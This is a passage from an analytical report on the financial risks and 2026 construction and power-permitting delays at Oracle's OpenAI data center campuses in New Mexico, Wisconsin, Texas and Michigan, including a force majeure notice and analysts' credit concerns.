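Optimists expect demand for computing to outlast any delay. In Constellation Research's *Oracle Q1 misses, but sees OCI revenue surging over next 4 years* (September 2025), the advisory firm's Holger Mueller predicted "great quarters" for Oracle's investors if construction did not hit "any snags". Bloomberg reported such snags three months later. After that report, RBC kept its neutral rating and its $250 price target, which was about 30% above Friday's close. RBC had lowered its target to $190 by July 2026, but the average among analysts was still about $265 and most recommended buying, according to Webull (2026).

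Oracle's figures for the quarter to August support this view. Customers were using 97.9% of its graphics processors, and Oracle was renewing or reselling capacity at a 20% premium. With demand this high, Oracle should still be able to find a customer for a building that opens a year late, even if OpenAI no longer wants it.

Pessimists doubt that the market will stay this strong. S&P's Andrew Chang told Reuters that the mismatch between Oracle's leases of 15 to 19 years and customer contracts of up to five years was an "absolutely key risk". Oracle needs demand to hold up for at least a decade after OpenAI's five years end, or it will owe rent on buildings that it can't fill at a good price. A delay adds to this risk by giving demand more time to weaken before Oracle has earned anything from the building.

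Alex Haissl of the brokerage Rothschild & Co Redburn, who recommends selling the shares, told Reuters that the market "still assumes that these data centers come online on time" and earn the expected profits. In September 2026, after Oracle's notice to the developer in New Mexico, Jackson Ader of the bank KeyBanc said investors were worried that Oracle would have to wait longer to book its backlog as revenue. Oracle also has less cash than its larger rivals to get through the wait, he said.

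Kevin Koharki, an accounting professor at Purdue University, considers even BBB- too generous. Koharki (2026), in *S&P kept Oracle investment grade. Its own numbers don't support that call*, points out that Oracle's debt is forecast to rise 412% between 2022 and 2028 while its interest costs rise only 271%. He argues that this would require much cheaper borrowing just as Oracle's finances get worse. Part of the gap may instead arise because S&P counts lease commitments as debt before any rent is due. His other objection, which is harder to answer, is that S&P kept the rating at investment grade while conceding that Oracle's credit measures were not at that level at the time. S&P did so because it expected Oracle to be "harvesting cash flow" in the third, fourth and fifth years of its contracts. If a campus opens a year late, and its contract term starts only then, that cash flow would also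 come a year later.

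## What happened at the sites in 2026

In 2026, power became the main obstacle at two of the four campuses that Oracle is equipping under the 4.5 GW agreement. The New Mexico campus had buildings but no electricity, and Wisconsin's regulator restarted its review of a power line. The latest dates for all four campuses still fall in 2028, though one forecast for Wisconsin runs into 2029.

| Campus | Latest date for the whole campus | Cause of any change | Oracle's position |
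|---|---|---|---|
| Project Jupiter, New Mexico | 2028 | Late gas pipeline and undecided air permit put the date at risk | "Remains on our planned schedule" (September 2026) |
| Port Washington, Wisconsin | 2028, as announced in October 2025; full power possibly as late as April 2029 | New review of the power line | No delay to any site its contract requires (December 2025) |
| Shackelford County, Texas | Construction of the last building ends in May 2028 | None known | Same general denial |
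| Saline Township, Michigan | Last quarter of 2028, by Epoch AI's April estimate | None known | Same general denial |

### New Mexico: the pipeline and the air permit

Project Jupiter is meant to generate its own electricity, so it needs a gas supply and a state air permit as well as generators. The developers first planned two gas-fired power plants. New Mexico had until 22 April 2026 to decide on the plants' air permits, but it moved the deadline to 21 July after receiving more than 7,000 public comments and agreeing to hold a hearing, News From The States reported.

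Five days after the original deadline, Oracle (2026) announced that fuel cells from Bloom Energy would replace the turbines and diesel generators. Fuel cells make electricity from gas through a chemical reaction, without burning it. Oracle planned up to 2.45 GW of them and expected nitrogen oxide emissions to fall by about 92%. It presented the change as an environmental improvement and said construction was on schedule. The change may also have avoided a long wait for turbines, although Oracle did not give that as a reason. The developers then had to update their permit application, and the fuel cells still needed a gas pipeline.

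The pipeline company Energy Transfer plans to supply the gas through a line called the Green Chile Project. Part of its route crosses land that the state holds in trust, and New Mexico's land commissioner, Stephanie Garcia Richard, refused permission in March and again on 15 July. In August, Energy Transfer's Transwestern unit told federal regulators that the line would enter service on 1 February 2027 instead of 15 August 2026, according to *Pipeline for $165 Billion Oracle Data Center Delayed to Next Year* (Stan, 2026). Oracle had warned the same regulators in May that "time is of the essence".

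The pipeline would carry up to 400 million cubic feet of gas a day. That flow would supply about 5 GW of power, which fuel cells running at roughly 50% efficiency would turn into 2.5 GW of electricity. The pipeline therefore seems sized to supply the whole campus.

The February date may also slip. On 5 October the state's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, called the federal environmental review of the pipeline inadequate because it left out the data center's emissions, as Bowling (2026) reported in *New Mexico AG challenges federal commission's review*. Torrez argued that the campus "cannot function without the pipeline" and that the pipeline has no other purpose. If the regulators accepted this argument, they might have to prepare a full environmental impact statement, which is more thorough than the assessment they had done.

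In July the New Mexico Environment Department scheduled an October hearing on Project Jupiter's air quality permit. Oracle objected that this risked missing a 23 November deadline for the decision (Bowling, 2026, *NM Environment Department schedules October hearing for Project Jupiter air quality permit*). A lawyer for the applicant, Yucca Growth Infrastructure, said the company would lose $325 million a month from November (Bowling, 2026, *Hearing for Project Jupiter data center's air quality permit application rescheduled*). The hearing officer, Max Shepherd, moved the hearing up to 14 September. Two environmental groups then accused Shepherd of bias and asked that he be disqualified, and he recused himself in August, News From The States reported.

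Later that month the state's Supreme Court halted the permit proceeding and suspended an emergency authorization to use water from a new well for construction (Willis, 2026, *New Mexico Supreme Court puts Project Jupiter air proceeding, emergency well authorization on hold*). The clean energy group New Energy Economy had argued that a hearing was premature while the pipeline lacked its own approvals. On 1 September the court refused the developers' request to resume part of the proceeding (News From The States). On 17 September it rejected the group's challenge and unanimously lifted the stay on the permit (Salas, 2026, *NM Supreme Court lifts stay on Project Jupiter permit*).

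The stay lasted only a few weeks, but the new hearing date was 7 December, twelve weeks after the previous one and two weeks after the deadline for a decision. Willis (2026) reported in *Project Jupiter developer waives air permit deadline* that by 5 November, Yucca had revised its application, waived the deadline and joined the state in asking to postpone the hearing. According to *State, developers ask to delay public hearing on Project Jupiter* (Gentin, 2026), this was the first time the developers had sought to delay the permit. Opponents and the court had caused much of the earlier delay, but this request resulted from the developer's own changes.

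Gentin also reported that the buildings already standing on the site had no power. Power therefore sets the finishing date for those buildings.

The original pipeline date and the lawyer's claim of losses from November suggest the developers wanted the first buildings running around the end of 2026. If so, the early phases are behind that plan. The developers can still target 2028 for the whole campus, because a pipeline that opens in February 2027 leaves almost two years to finish the rest.

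### The force majeure notice

On 24 September, a week after the court lifted its stay, Bloomberg reported that Oracle had sent a force majeure notice to the developer of Project Jupiter. A force majeure clause excuses or postpones a party's contractual duty when events outside its control prevent the party from fulfilling it. In the notice, Oracle cited possible delays in securing power.

The notice does not let Oracle leave the project. A person familiar with the matter told Reuters that Oracle is responsible for securing the site's power and cannot terminate the lease under any circumstances, as BNN Bloomberg reported. Oracle's rent rises once the campus is complete, and the notice extends the lower-rent period before then. Blue Owl, which owns the developer Stack Infrastructure, would still receive the higher rent for as long as originally planned, but starting later.

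The rent during development seems to make this lease an exception to Kehring's statement in December 2025 that Oracle pays nothing before the handover.

The person who spoke to Reuters also said that Blue Owl had about $3 billion of equity in the project, earning a 9% yield during development and about 11% after completion. Oracle also covers the debt costs. Blue Owl's yearly return on its equity is therefore:

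**During development: $3 billion × 9% = $270 million**

**After completion: $3 billion × 11% = $330 million**

The difference is $60 million a year, or $5 million a month. If power arrived a year late, Oracle would put off about $60 million of payments to Blue Owl. It would still have to pay the full rent later, but it wouldn't use up a year of the full-rent term on a campus it couldn't run.

That is little money for a company that spent $28.5 billion on capital projects in a single quarter, and far less than the revenue at stake, roughly $1.1 billion a month for each gigawatt. The lawyer's figure of $325 million a month is about twelve times Blue Owl's full return, so it must include other costs. The lawyer was also arguing for an earlier hearing and so had reason to choose a high estimate.

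Oracle responded that Project Jupiter "remains on our planned schedule", and Blue Owl said the notice did not change the financial commitments to the project. According to Wheatley, the notice was meant to delay payments if the campus missed its 2028 target. Oracle could have sent it while still expecting the campus to be on time, but it evidently thought the risk of a delay was serious enough to act on two years ahead.

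Oracle's shares fell about 4% that day. The postponed rent is too small to explain the fall, which probably had more to do with the prospect of late revenue and with Oracle's weak cash position.

### Wisconsin: the power line

The Port Washington campus, which Vantage calls Lighthouse, depends on a new power line. In August 2026 Wisconsin's utility regulator decided to restart its review of the line, and a new application followed in September.

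The data firm Aterio set out three scenarios for the site, with full power arriving in August 2028, October 2028 or April 2029. Each includes an earlier stage of partial power. The last building also needs commissioning. If that took three months and had to wait for full power, only the August scenario would allow the whole campus to open in 2028, the companies' target.

| Full power | Last building ready after three months of commissioning |
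|---|---|
| August 2028 | November 2028 |
| October 2028 | January 2029 |
| April 2029 | July 2029 |

Partial power would reduce the effect, because Oracle could start running the first buildings, and probably earning revenue from them, before the line was finished. The revenue would depend on how many buildings the early supply could support.

The campus is also the subject of a dispute over $7 billion of collateral, which is security against a failure to pay. Such a dispute can tie up money or credit while construction continues, so it does not by itself mean the campus will open later.

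### Texas and Michigan

The main change at Abilene was the reported end of the 0.6 GW expansion in March 2026. Oracle publicly disputed coverage of the decision. Ending the expansion did not delay the eight original buildings, which were not part of it, but it removed some spare capacity that OpenAI could have used if another campus was delayed.

The Shackelford County campus will be an early test of the new sites. Its first building is due to open in about August 2027, according to Epoch AI. A delay of more than a few months would push the campus's first capacity into 2028.

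Michigan's utility regulator approved the power supply for the campus in Saline Township. This removed one of the uncertainties that remain in New Mexico and Wisconsin, although the utility still has to deliver the electricity. After Blue Owl left the talks, the project seems to have found funding through the $14 billion of debt tied to Oracle's credit rating.

### How the 2026 delays compare with Bloomberg's report

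The best-documented obstacles of 2026 were a pipeline route, an air permit and a power line, whereas Bloomberg's sources had mainly blamed shortages of labor and materials. Several arose too late to explain a decision Oracle had supposedly made by December 2025. Garcia Richard first refused the pipeline route in March 2026, the pipeline's official date moved in August, and Wisconsin restarted its review the same month.

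The lack of documented labor shortages at these sites is only weak evidence against Bloomberg's account. A permit dispute produces applications, hearings and court orders that reporters can read, but a contractor who can't find enough electricians may tell only the developer, and a late shipment of switchgear may never appear in a public filing. Power and permits would therefore look like the main causes of delay in public records even if shortages of workers and equipment were just as common.

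The 2028 target for Project Jupiter matches the later year in Bloomberg's report, and Koomey had guessed that the campus was one of the unnamed sites. But the match is weak evidence of a delay unless Oracle had once planned to finish the same work in 2027. The original pipeline date suggests that the developers wanted some capacity well before 2028, but it doesn't show that they planned to complete the campus by then. Comparing a construction schedule from before December 2025 with a later version for the same buildings would show whether the date had moved.
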